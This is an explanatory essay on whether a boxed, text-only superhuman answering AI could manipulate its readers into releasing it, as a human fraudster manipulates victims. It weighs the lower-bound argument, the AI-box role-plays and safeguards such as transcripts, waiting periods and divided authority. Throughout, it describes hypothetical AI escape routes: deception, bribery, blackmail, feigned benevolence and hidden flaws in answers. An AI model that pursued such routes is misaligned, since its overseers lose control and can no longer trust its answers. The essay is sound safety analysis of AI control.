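# How a text-only superhuman answering system differs from a human fraudster

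## The answering system, its readers and the comparison with fraud

An *answering system*, called an oracle in the AI safety literature, is an AI that only answers questions and is intended to affect the world only through its written answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined ways of controlling such a system and judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Nobody has a reliable method for giving a machine far more capable than people goals that people would endorse, and much of the appeal of an answering system is that it seems to postpone the need for one. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, describe the hope that such a system would affect the world only through its user. It might even help researchers work out how to build more independent systems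 safely.

The user is also the weak point, because someone who reads an answer can act on it, and people talk one another into foolish and harmful acts every day. Doubters of the arrangement therefore often point to fraud. They argue that if ordinary con artists can get strangers to hand over their savings, a superhuman system should be able to get whatever it seeks from its readers. The strength of this argument depends on how similar the two cases are, and they differ in many ways.

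### The arrangement

Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes the machine as a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only through text messages. Its operators can add as much physical security as they like, and Armstrong suggests a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), high explosives and a concrete bunker. He argues that with good physical security, the AI could escape only through the people who exchange messages with it.

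The *readers* are the people who put questions to the system, read its answers and can act on them. They are few, known to the operators, and aware that they are dealing with a machine. Any of them could do something for the system that they should not: grant it access, say by connecting it to a network; run a program from one of its answers on an outside computer; or carry out a plan whose full consequences only the system understands. A reader who grants access knowingly breaks a rule, but running the program or following the plan may feel like ordinary use of the answers. This is why Armstrong worries about brilliant technology with an undetectable "poison pill" inside.

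*Confinement* means limiting the system's influence to its answers, so that it gains no further access, resources or freedom through its readers. Walls alone cannot secure this. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out that even an AI behind perfect walls can affect the world through its answers. The routes they list include feigned benevolence, bribery, blackmail, and answers whose effects indirectly lead to the system's release.

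How easily the system could manipulate its readers depends on what the operators let it write. Armstrong considers an extreme case in which it can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and expects that it would then need far longer to manipulate anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a fixed list of answers that the designers have reason to think safe. Operators could also reset the system after each question, which would stop some long-term plans from forming. The comparison with fraud is strongest when none of these limits applies and the system writes free prose for readers who return with question after question. It has little relevance to the narrow tools, such as algebra programs, that Sarma and Hay also call oracles. An AI assistant that browses the web or sends email is not an answering system in this sense, since it has other ways to act.

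### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair means or foul. A sound proof persuades, and so does a lie.

*Manipulation* here means persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Philosophers have not settled on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the proposed accounts into three kinds, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each has trouble with some familiar tactic. Nagging hides nothing and need not involve a false belief, yet most people would call it manipulative. It fits the working definition only to the extent that it wears judgment down instead of informing it. The entry also describes Radim Belohrad's view that manipulators conceal their intentions.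 On this view, a target can know that someone is trying to influence her and still be wrong about the purpose. A reader of an answering system could similarly know that a machine wrote the text but be wrong about what the text is meant to achieve.

*Social engineering* is getting a person to give access, information or money by influencing them rather than attacking a computer. The term comes from computer security, where official definitions require deceit. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects several of these, including one that covers deceiving someone into revealing sensitive information, gaining unauthorised access or committing fraud by first winning the person's trust. Writers on answering systems use the term more loosely. Armstrong applies it to a system that offers its readers a world without poverty or disease, even though such an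 offer might be truthful.

### One fraud, taken apart

A woman gets a text message that appears to come from her bank. It warns of a suspicious transfer and gives a number to call. The man who answers says he works in the bank's security department, thieves are in her account now, and her savings will be safe if she moves them to a new account he has opened for her. She transfers her savings to the account, which actually belongs to him.

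The text message is the *contact*. The *pretext* is the false story that explains who the caller is and why he is involved. The *lure* is the benefit, real or invented, that a fraudster offers to get the target to comply; here it is the safety of her savings. The *request* is the transfer. Some of the costliest scams that Americans reported in 2025 began with such fake security alerts, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*. In Quartz (2026), Patty Hsue, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission, explains that the losses are so high because "consumers really think they are moving their money to protect it", and so they move all of it, including their retirement accounts.

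An answering system's dealings with a reader divide up the same way, but the details differ. The reader makes the contact by asking a question, and there may be no pretext. The lure could be a solution to the reader's problem, and the request could be an instruction in the answer to install something.

### The comparison as an argument

Set out in steps, the comparison runs:

1. Human fraudsters succeed against ordinary people.
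2. The answering system is more capable than human fraudsters.
3. Therefore the answering system would succeed against its readers.

The conclusion depends on the *lower-bound argument*, the inference that a superhuman system could do at least as well as human fraudsters at whatever they achieve. Armstrong makes the same kind of argument from role-playing games in which a person playing a boxed AI persuaded some of his human gatekeepers to let him out.

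There is plenty of evidence for the first premise, but it is limited. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and over $12 billion the year before. More than a million of the 2025 reports concerned imposter scams, in which the fraudster pretends to be someone else. Most reported imposter scams cost people nothing, according to *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026), and the $3.5 billion in imposter losses came from the rest. The figures also exclude messages that people deleted without telling anyone. They show that fraud works on some people, often enough to be profitable, but they don't give a fraudster's success rate with a particular person, which would be more relevant to a system with a handful of readers.

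The second premise depends on what the system is "more capable" at. A machine could be better at physics than every human physicist and still be a mediocre salesman. Armstrong observes that evolution has made people very good at social skills and less good at science and engineering, and he infers that an AI that matched people socially would probably far surpass them technically. The reverse does not follow, so technical brilliance in an answering system would be weak evidence that it could also outdo a practised con artist at deception. Defining the system as superhuman at everything makes the premise true by definition, but leaves open whether anyone will build such a system.

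A single success might be enough, since confinement has failed if one reader connects the system to a network even once. Armstrong and O'Rourke build this into their mathematical model, where the system picks one output from a set and at least one member of the set eventually leads to its release. A system that values release above everything else will pick such an output. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this assumption deliberately pessimistic, and they concede that nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people through answers. A designer who wants a safety margin is prudent to assume that such an output exists. The comparison with fraud is meant to show that one probably does exist, and that claim needs an argument.

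### What an argument from analogy needs

In its simplest form, an argument from analogy is that two things are alike in certain known respects, so a further feature of the first also belongs to the second. Here, the first is a fraudster working on a target, the second is an answering system working on a reader, and the further feature is success.

An argument by analogy cannot be judged by counting resemblances, because a resemblance may have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

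The resemblances therefore have to lie in whatever produces the result. The entry discusses Mary Hesse's 1966 work, which required a causal link in the known case between the shared features and the feature being inferred. Hesse rejected an analogy if the other case turned out to lack an essential part of that causal link. The entry considers her conditions somewhat too strict, since a strong correlation can support an analogy before anyone knows the cause. For example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties common to lightning and laboratory electricity, guessed that lightning would also be drawn to metal points, and called for the experiment. Paul Bartha's later version keeps the core of Hesse's idea. It requires an advocate to explain what connects the shared features to the result in the known case. It also rules out any "critical disanalogy", meaning a known difference between the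 cases at a point on which that connection depends.

In the bank fraud, the result of the test depends on why the woman moved her money. If she did it because she believed she was talking to her bank, the caller's false identity deceived her, and a system whose readers know what it is has no equivalent. She may instead have been persuaded by the caller's quick, reassuring reply to every doubt she raised, which a superhuman system could presumably manage at least as well. Both explanations may be partly true, and their relative importance may vary from one fraud to the next.

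The lower-bound argument also has a stronger conclusion than an ordinary analogy, namely that the system would do *at least* as well as the fraudster. Extra skill supports that conclusion only if the fraud succeeded because of skill and the system has everything else the fraud required. The step from the argument's second line to its third depends on this unstated premise, and most disagreement about the comparison is about that premise.

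Some analogies aim to show that a hypothesis is probable, and others only that it deserves investigation. According to the encyclopedia entry, these aims should be kept apart. Its example is Thomas Reid's argument in 1785 that the other planets might well have inhabitants, since they resemble the Earth in many ways. Susan Stebbing thought the argument suggestive because its claim was modest. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. Superhuman answering systems are now about as little explored as the planets were in Reid's time. Even allowing for an objection like Mill's, the fraud comparison can be a reason to take the danger seriously, but it needs much more support before it can serve as an estimate of how likely the danger is.

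### The differences

The table lists the ways in which the two cases differ or may differ. Any of these differences could favour the system, disadvantage it or make no difference to it, depending on the part that feature plays in a successful fraud.

| Difference | Human fraudster | Answering system |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Text messages, phone calls, email, social media, search results | Written answers only |
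| Identity | Often false: a bank, an official, a suitor | The readers know it is an AI |
| Skill and patience | Human skill; limited hours and energy | Superhuman by assumption; does not tire |
| Knowledge of the target | Often slight at first contact | Whatever the readers' questions reveal, plus general knowledge of people |
| Track record | None with this target, or a fake one | Past answers, some of which readers have checked |
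| Lure | Usually invented | Possibly real |
| Cost and choice of target | Cheap attempts on many strangers, then a focus on those who respond | A few readers, whom the operators select |
| Punishment | Prosecution, lawsuits, seizure of money | No court can try it; the operators can shut it down or alter it |
| Motive | Money, as a rule | In dispute |

Fraudsters use several channels. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that text messages were the most common means of contact in 2025, while social media accounted for the largest losses. About half of all reported losses came from investment scams, which lure victims with the promise of profit. Human fraudsters can also be patient. PYMNTS's *FTC Sounds Alarm as Imposter Scams Steal $3.5 Billion* quotes a consumer alert about romance scammers who build a relationship over time before bringing up money and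 offering to help the victim invest.

Fear of punishment is hard to measure even in people. The FTC brought 40 law enforcement actions over fraudulent schemes in its 2025 fiscal year, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). Comparing that count with the 3 million reports would understate the risk of punishment, because one action can cover a scheme with many victims and the count excludes criminal prosecutions.

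## The view that human fraud sets a lower bound

People who take this view think the reader is the weakest part of the setup, and ask what a mind better than ours could do with a written conversation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave the boldest version in *The AI-Box Experiment* (2002). He imagines someone proposing to seal an AI in hardware with a single channel to its programmers. A critic replies that the strength of the box makes no difference, because "Humans are not secure." If the machine thinks faster and better than a person, the critic adds, "it can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

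Armstrong argues this at more length in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, his companion to *Thinking inside the box*. He calls social engineering the system's most dangerous tool and its fastest way of gaining power. He asks people to imagine how they would escape if they were in the system's place and had its intellectual resources. Most can think of three or four plausible methods, he says, and the system would think of those and better ones. He also expects it to find each reader's weaknesses and exploit rivalries inside an institution more skilfully than any human could.

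In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to state the confinement problem formally and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. A later survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), describes a concern that he and others have raised about the human guards. An AI could study their background, training, beliefs and state of mind, and use what it learned to deceive, befriend, blackmail or bribe them. The lower-bound argument is that if human ability is enough for an AI to escape, superhuman ability is too. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) comes close to stating this argument when it says that an AI with merely human-level powers of social manipulation could have many ways to escape.

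Some of what these writers fear has little to do with fraud. Armstrong warns that the economy or society could come to rely on an answering system so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. This could happen without anyone being fooled. A fraud normally ends when the victim recognizes it, but people who depend on a system may see the danger clearly and still keep it running.

The routes that Armstrong and O'Rourke list also vary in how closely they resemble fraud. Social manipulation and feigned benevolence have obvious counterparts in fraud. Blackmail works by threat, and a bribe, unlike a con artist's lure, may be genuine. An answer could also free the system through its distant effects on the world, without persuading anyone to free it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that very weak manipulative oracles already exist, such as news aggregation programs that feed users stories reinforcing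 what they already think. These programs don't use false names or request money. The success of human fraudsters is therefore evidence about some of these routes and nearly irrelevant to others.

### When the inference is valid

Suppose that a fraud's chance of success with a given target depends on several causes, such as a false identity, a reassuring voice, skill in conversation, patience and knowledge of the target. For each cause *i*, let *f*ᵢ be how much of it the fraudster has and *s*ᵢ how much the answering system has. Let *P* be the chance of success that a given mixture of causes produces. The lower-bound argument is valid if two conditions hold:

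- *s*ᵢ ≥ *f*ᵢ for every cause *i*, so the system matches or exceeds the fraudster in everything that matters.
- *P* never falls when one of the causes increases.

It then follows that *P*(*s*) ≥ *P*(*f*). Much of the argument's appeal is that nobody has to know how much each cause contributes.

The condition on *P* is plausible, though it could fail. For instance, visible cleverness might put a reader on guard. The condition on the individual causes is more doubtful, because an answering system has no voice and its readers know that it is a machine. If having a voice or being taken for a human contributes to a fraud's success, the system has less of that cause than the fraudster, and the conclusion no longer follows. The conclusion may still be true, but only if the system's advantages outweigh what it lacks, a further premise called the *compensation premise* here.

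How believable that premise is depends on how the causes combine. Suppose a fraudster succeeds with 10 targets in 100, 4 because of his false identity and 6 because of his skill in conversation. A system with no false identity but twice as many successes from skill would succeed with 12. Suppose instead that 20 targets in 100 believe the caller works for their bank, and half of those 20 do as he asks. The fraudster again succeeds with 10. A system that cannot pose as a bank would have no such believers to persuade, so it would succeed with none, however skilled it was in conversation.

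The fake bank call described earlier looks more like the latter case, since the caller's instructions make sense only if he works for the bank. A defender of the lower bound can reply that the system could instead choose an approach that works in writing and requires no false identity. This is a good reply, but it limits the supporting evidence to what people have achieved in writing while being open about who they were. Of the billions of dollars that Americans lose to fraud each year, only the losses that fit this description would still be relevant.

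A lower bound can also be true and very low. If a skilled fraudster working openly and in writing succeeded with one careful reader in a thousand, a system that did "at least as well" might also succeed with one in a thousand. Yudkowsky's critic claims far more, that the system can probably take over a human mind, which means it would succeed more often than not. Facts about human fraudsters cannot establish that rate without an estimate of how far the system would surpass them and how much the extra ability would achieve against someone who is expecting it.

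### Where the compensation premise comes from

Armstrong points out that an AI able to reason a thousand times faster than a person could research and think through every reply without a noticeable delay, and he expects this to improve its social skills considerably. Its operators could save a copy at the peak of its energy or motivation and reload that copy whenever performance declined. Several copies trained in different skills could work together without the difficulty human organisations have in sharing information. He therefore asks people to picture the system as a "committee of extremely smart and convincing people, working together perfectly at high speeds".

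These are reasons to expect the system to beat a human fraudster at preparation, consistency and stamina, but Armstrong does not weigh them against what the system lacks. He says that restricting it to text messages feels safer only superficially, then discusses its powers of social engineering without estimating how much the restriction takes away. The committee picture also assumes part of what it is supposed to show, because its members are described as "convincing". The three or four methods that most people can think of may not work either, since a plan that seems plausible to its inventor may fail the first time someone tries it.

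Yudkowsky argues that restricting the machine to text would not protect the reader, because the machine thinks faster and better. He does not explain why better thinking would make up for lacking a voice or having a known identity. The survey's account of an AI studying its guards suggests another advantage, knowledge of the target. That knowledge would help compensate if the system could learn enough about its readers from their questions.

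Babcock and colleagues assert the conclusion more than they argue for it. They write that an AI with superhuman intelligence "would be quite persuasive indeed", as if persuasiveness came with intelligence. Yet their own guidelines include a list of separate "cognitive superpowers", taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which social manipulation is one item alongside hacking, strategy and technology research. They also mention that Deep Blue, the chess computer, could beat people only at chess. If a system can have some of these abilities without the others, they need to argue separately that it would be persuasive.

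The gap is easier to see in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three researchers. It argues that because people are quite vulnerable to manipulation, a sufficiently clever AI might persuade or trick its operator into releasing it. But the manipulation that people are known to fall for comes from other people, who can telephone, visit and lie about who they are. The argument therefore assumes either that those means contribute little or that a confined machine can make up for lacking them. Since the conclusion is only that the AI "might" succeed, a weak version of the second assumption may be enough.

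Armstrong and O'Rourke don't need the premise, because their model assumes that the system can secure its release. They make this assumption to test two designs, one that rewards the system only for answers nobody reads and another that limits what it can write. If a design is safe when manipulation is always possible, it is also safe when manipulation is difficult. But their model isn't evidence for the lower bound, because it assumes the system's ability to manipulate people without demonstrating it.

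### The role-plays

The nearest thing to direct evidence in this literature comes from informal role-playing games that Armstrong cites. He reports that Yudkowsky, playing the AI, persuaded the guard to release him in three of five attempts. *The AGI Containment Problem* reports that other people have repeated the result.

In one respect the role-plays are better evidence than fraud. The player had only text and could not use a false identity, because the guard knew what the player was supposed to be. Yudkowsky also forbade the AI player to offer the guard anything of real value, and accidental releases did not count. A reliable result under these conditions would show that voice and false identity are unnecessary, and the lower-bound argument could start from there without having to show that something else makes up for their absence.

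However, the result is not reliable. There were only five attempts, and the guards were volunteers. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated confining a superhuman AI and said they could not imagine how one would persuade them. The players agreed to reveal only the outcome, so outsiders cannot tell why the guards gave in, or whether the same reasons would persuade someone guarding a real AI. The stakes were also low, since a guard who gave in lost a small payment and did not release a real AI.

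The rules Yudkowsky drew up after the first two tests also favour the AI player in ways that a real operator could avoid. One guard has sole power over the decision, must keep talking for an agreed minimum time and may not consult friends. If the guard asks to test something the AI has provided, the AI player decides what the test shows. Yudkowsky describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". They show that a human can persuade a guard in writing, but not how often this would happen in a real installation.

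### What holders of the view concede

People who hold the lower-bound view are less certain than their most quoted lines suggest. Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that nobody knows how easily answers can manipulate people, and they say it is unclear what precautions readers would take. Babcock and colleagues note that very few people need to deal with the system directly, so operators can screen and train them carefully. Protecting this small group is therefore easier than protecting the staff of a large company, they say, but its members could face extremely clever trickery. Yampolskiy claims only that his protocol "might delay" the harm from superhuman AI while people benefit from the AI's abilities.

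Armstrong argues that physical confinement is a worthwhile precaution even if the system can talk its way out, because it removes the many escape routes that do not go through a person. He also thinks a safe answering system would be easier to specify than a safe independent AI. Libertarians and communists would want to give an independent AI very different values, but they could agree that an answering system should stay in its box and answer accurately. He concludes that answering systems are "strictly safer" than AIs that act freely.

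That conclusion does not depend on whether the fraud comparison succeeds. Even if an answering system could always manipulate its readers, an AI with its own access to the world would not need to manipulate anyone. The conclusion does assume that the two systems are equally capable. If confinement made operators confident enough to build a more powerful system than they would otherwise have risked, they could lose some or all of the safety it provided.

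Even a system that persuades its reader may not escape, because the reader may lack the power to release it. But the woman in the bank fraud needed no one else's approval to empty her account, nor did the guard in the role-plays to open the box. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that an institution can avoid giving anyone that much power by dividing duties among several people, verifying identities independently and requiring approval through a separate channel, so that no single conversation transfers decisive control. He grants for the sake of argument that a superhuman system could manipulate people, so his objection would apply even if the lower-bound argument were sound.

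Luuk makes this claim only for well-designed institutions, and he expects commercial pressure to erode approvals that slow people down. His simulations don't test this claim, because they model the delay that authorisation causes but not persuasion. Divided authority can stop a reader from connecting the system to a network, but it protects much less against harmful acts the reader is allowed to do alone, such as running a program that came with an answer.

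## The view that the system lacks what fraud depends on

Luuk's safeguards should hold even if the system is good at manipulating people. But perhaps it would be bad at it, because fraud depends on conditions that an answering system lacks. The caller in the bank fraud hid who he was and gave the woman a reason to act before she had time to think. She also stayed on the phone with him, when calling the number on her bank card would have exposed him.

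Readers of an answering system are in a much better position than a fraudster's victims, because they know what is writing to them and can wait a week before acting, show the text to colleagues and keep every word of it. If fraud succeeds mainly because its victims cannot do these things, its success is poor evidence about whether confining the system would work.

Few writers apply this argument directly to confined AI. The best-developed arguments that people are hard to persuade concern voters, newspaper readers and social media users. Some of the limits on persuasion they describe do not apply to someone whose job is to read the system's answers.

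### What readers can do that fraud victims cannot

A fraudster gains authority by posing as a bank or a government office. An answering system's instruction to install a program has only as much authority as its readers give to a machine. They may give it a lot, but they know where the instruction came from.

The system can claim that a matter is urgent, but it cannot keep a reader on the phone. Operators could require a waiting period before anyone acts on an answer. But some answers, such as a warning about a spreading disease, are useful only if people act on them quickly.

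The value of consulting a colleague depends on whether the two people make the same mistakes. Suppose a reader and the colleague who checks his decisions would each wrongly approve one harmful request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. But the colleague reads the same text, and an argument that convinced the reader may convince her too. If she approves eight in ten of the requests he wrongly approved, eight in a hundred harmful requests get through.

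*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the related objection that an AI could also influence a person's close allies and most of the information that person sees. A confined system has no access to its readers' social media, but it can influence any colleague who also reads its answers. The best reviewer may therefore be someone who understands the subject but never uses the system. Secrecy rules could make such a person hard to find. If the operators forbid readers to discuss their work with outsiders, they isolate those readers much as a fraudster would.

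Records make failed attempts dangerous for the system. Let *s* be the chance that one attempt at manipulation succeeds and *d* the chance that the operators notice a failed one, and suppose they shut the system down the first time they notice. If the system keeps trying, its chance of ever succeeding is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*). With *s* at 1%, that chance is 1% if the operators notice every failure, about 2% if they notice half, and about 50% if they notice only one in a hundred. The operators would easily spot a plea for network access in a transcript, but they might mistake a hidden flaw in a design for an honest error, or never find it.

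Fraud statistics only partly support the claim that con artists need these conditions. The number of imposter scams shows how common false identity is. Haste seems less essential, since romance scammers can be very patient, which gives their victims plenty of time to think and to ask a friend. If time alone were a strong protection, slow frauds would not make money. Unlike an answering system's readers, however, many of these victims are still wrong about who is writing to them.

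### How people filter what they are told

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he reasons from evolution that communication survives only if senders and receivers both benefit on average. If listening had usually harmed listeners, they would have evolved to stop. He thinks humans became able to accept more information because they got better at checking it, and he rejects the idea that they began gullible and slowly learned suspicion. Chimpanzees are more suspicious than we are, and generally ignore a person who points to where something is.

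Mercier calls this checking "open vigilance". People compare a new claim with what they already know, and if the two clash, they tend to reject the claim unless they hear a good argument for it or trust its source. Trust depends on the source's competence and its incentive to be honest. Mercier would not believe his brother's advice to fold in a poker game, because their interests are opposed. People who can neither judge an argument nor trust its source usually keep their existing belief.

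Two more of his claims favour confinement. The first is that tired or distracted people are harder to persuade because they stop changing their minds at all. He cites the Korean War, in which captors starved and beat prisoners while trying to convert them to communism, with almost no success. If he is right, a system that never tires would gain less from wearing its readers down than Armstrong's picture of a tireless committee suggests. The second is that people check a belief most carefully when it has practical consequences for them. A reader should therefore check a request for network access more carefully than a curious fact.

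But good arguments and trust can both overcome a reader's initial doubts, and a superhuman system might have both. By assumption it is highly competent, but nobody knows its incentives. A reader could treat it like the poker opponent and ignore whatever he cannot verify, but then it would be of little use. Operators want such a system partly because it can tell them things they would not otherwise have believed, and they would lose much of that benefit if they relied on readers to reject surprising answers.

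Mercier's own example of openness shows the danger for confinement. Bertrand Russell, David Hilbert and others had spent years trying to give mathematics simple logical foundations. In Mercier's telling, they gave up as soon as they read Kurt Gödel's proof that this was impossible. A written argument was enough to change experts' minds about their life's work. Gödel was right, but a superhuman system could write a wrong argument that its readers find just as convincing.

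Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with Mercier that writers have exaggerated how gullible people are, but finds his claim that deception is rare and unsuccessful much less persuasive. *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, the web page for Mercier's book, attributes false confessions and belief in quack medicine to bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well. That may be a fair description of daily life, where people encounter such bugs mostly by accident, but it is less reassuring when a system could search for them.

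### Which limits apply to a paid reader

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI can persuade people but doubts that this will make as much difference as some claim. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, he says, and changing a view the person already holds is harder still.

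*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) illustrates the attention problem with a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and only 10–20% of those who replied kept talking to the chatbot for an hour or more. People in persuasion experiments, by contrast, have agreed to take part and tend to trust the AI by default, which Tadepalli calls "easy-mode persuasion".

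A paid reader is much more like the person in the experiment. She has asked the system a question and her job is to read the answer carefully, so the system already has her attention. Mercier's case is also weaker here. He says that the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive if he could talk to each of his readers and answer their objections, and that lack of time prevents this kind of persuasion on a large scale. An answering system has only a few readers and can reply to every objection they raise.

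Readers' firm opinions give them some protection, depending on the request. Readers often consult the system because they have no firm opinion on the question, so there may be little resistance to overcome. But operators can train readers to hold a very firm opinion about one thing, such as never connecting the system to a network. That training would help against an open request for release. It would do little against a flawed vaccine design, because using the design breaks no rule.

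In *Language models are persuasive*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford reviews two large experiments from 2025 and concludes that there are no "Words of Power" that unlock a person's mind. The AI systems in those experiments persuaded people mainly with facts and arguments, as people do. He adds that the measured changes in opinion might not last or lead to action, and that someone who hears one side will probably hear the other side too.

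These points apply differently to a reader. The lack of magic words is reassuring, but the evidence comes from tests of systems that were not superhuman. A short-lived change of mind could be enough if a reader can grant access in a minute. A waiting period would be valuable if such changes usually fade, but some last. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, an effect that persisted two months later. Voters get opposing messages whether they want them or not, but a reader may hear no opposing case unless the operators assign someone to make it.

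Stafford also expects people to stop trusting AI systems that lie to them. This should work better with a few readers who keep records than with the general public. But withdrawing trust protects them only if they discover a lie before it does serious harm, and a system could be truthful for years before telling a lie that does such harm.

### Reasons that survive checking

There is some evidence that careful readers could catch a persuasive system's errors. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so someone with time to check facts would have more errors to find. AISI warns that this does not mean false claims persuade better than true ones. Accuracy may fall because a model that packs its answers with facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. A superhuman system might have many more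 reliable facts to draw on, and then its persuasive answers would not contain these errors.

The system might not need false claims. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the person and itself. Binder treats this honest persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become, and this bound does not depend on human fraud.

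This is a serious problem for the view that readers are safe because they can check the system's answers. A reader who spends a week on such a proposal, shows it to three colleagues and compares it with earlier answers may find that every statement in it is true. To keep the system confined, they would also have to ask what else the proposed action would do and whether the system would gain from it.

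### The unknown upper limit

When asked, Mercier agreed that AI persuasion would level off not far above the level of the most persuasive people alive, explaining that complicated subjects require more attention than most people will give. That is a good reason to expect a limit on mass persuasion, but not on persuading people whose job is to pay attention. Mercier also said he knew little about large language models.

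Other evidence for a limit on persuasion is narrow. Bocconi University describes a study suggesting that language models may be close to the limit of how persuasive a single political message can be. A reader who asks follow-up questions for months is in a very different situation, and Stafford notes that dialogue persuades better than broadcasting. Wojtowicz writes in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* that we lack a complete theoretical understanding of why persuasion takes people so much effort. Without one, nobody can calculate how much of that effort a more capable mind would still need.

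The best reply to the optimists is therefore that nobody knows where the upper limit is. All past con artists and propagandists were human, so their failures do not show what a superhuman system could achieve. Their successes do not show this either, which weakens the lower-bound argument. It may still be prudent to assume that the limit is high, but that does not make a high limit more likely.

Even the ability of current systems is hard to judge. Linch's best guess is that they fall between the median person and the median professional. He gives more weight to their modest effects in the world than to experiments, though he suspects that experiments may understate what AI can do. In an OpenAI test, human raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of those written by people on a Reddit debating forum. When researchers in Zurich secretly let the same model post on the forum,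 it reached the 98th percentile at changing minds. But the two tests measured different things, and in the secret one the AI invented identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor. Its success may partly reflect a kind of deception that an answering system's readers would not face.

### Evidence that would count against the view

A direct test would instruct a persuasive system to get two groups of readers to break a harmless but clearly stated rule. One group would have to decide alone and at once, while the other would have a day to think, a colleague to consult and a full transcript. If both groups broke the rule equally often, time, consultation and records would not have protected the second group. The view would also be weakened if readers became easier to persuade over months of use, or if many fraud victims turned out to have known who was asking and taken independent advice before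 they paid.

Experiments already provide some evidence against this view. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI beat skilled human persuaders in written conversation, despite having no voice or body. But the conversations that changed people's opinions lasted only 8 to 15 minutes, according to Linch, and the donations in a further test amounted to fractions of a pound. Neither task involved persuading people to break a rule they had agreed to keep, with a colleague checking their decision.

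## The view that motive matters more than skill

The AI systems in those experiments tried to change people's minds because researchers told them to. Nobody would tell an answering system to manipulate its readers, and it may have no reason of its own to do so. A fraudster, by definition, wants something from his target. A system whose answers depend only on what is true could know every trick con artists have used without ever trying one on a reader.

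The lower-bound argument leaves out motive. The chance that a system deliberately manipulates a reader is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Human fraud is evidence only about the chance of success, since every fraudster in the statistics was trying. If the chance that the system tries is zero, its skill makes no difference.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

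In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that the loss of control they fear requires an AI with intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. Confinement restricts the ways of acting, but the researchers would also remove the goals. They define a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts items into classes has no such preference if it is trained only to fit what its designers observed, but it gains one if they artificially count one class twice as heavily as another.

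*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed version of this view. It describes a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The training data record most text as something a person claimed, so a lawyer's "my client is innocent" is recorded as the fact that the lawyer said it. The predictor then has to estimate how likely it is that the client is innocent. An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing and may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, whereas this predictor is supposed to explain those drives without adopting them.

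The answering system is called "disinterested" because the effects of its answers never influence its training. Such a predictor could forecast that a certain message would persuade a reader to release it, but it would have no reason to write that message.

They also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To get harmful answers past the system's own safety check, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect such patterns to be very rare among all possible predictors, and nothing in training that ignores the effects of answers would favour them. They prove that the probability of a dangerous predictor is small, given assumptions about this rarity and about how training behaves.

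The proof holds only if those assumptions do, and the step that separates claims from facts is so far a list of requirements, not a finished method. The argument also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes how someone could turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then doing it, in which case the motive comes from that person and not from the system.

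### Predictions that make themselves true

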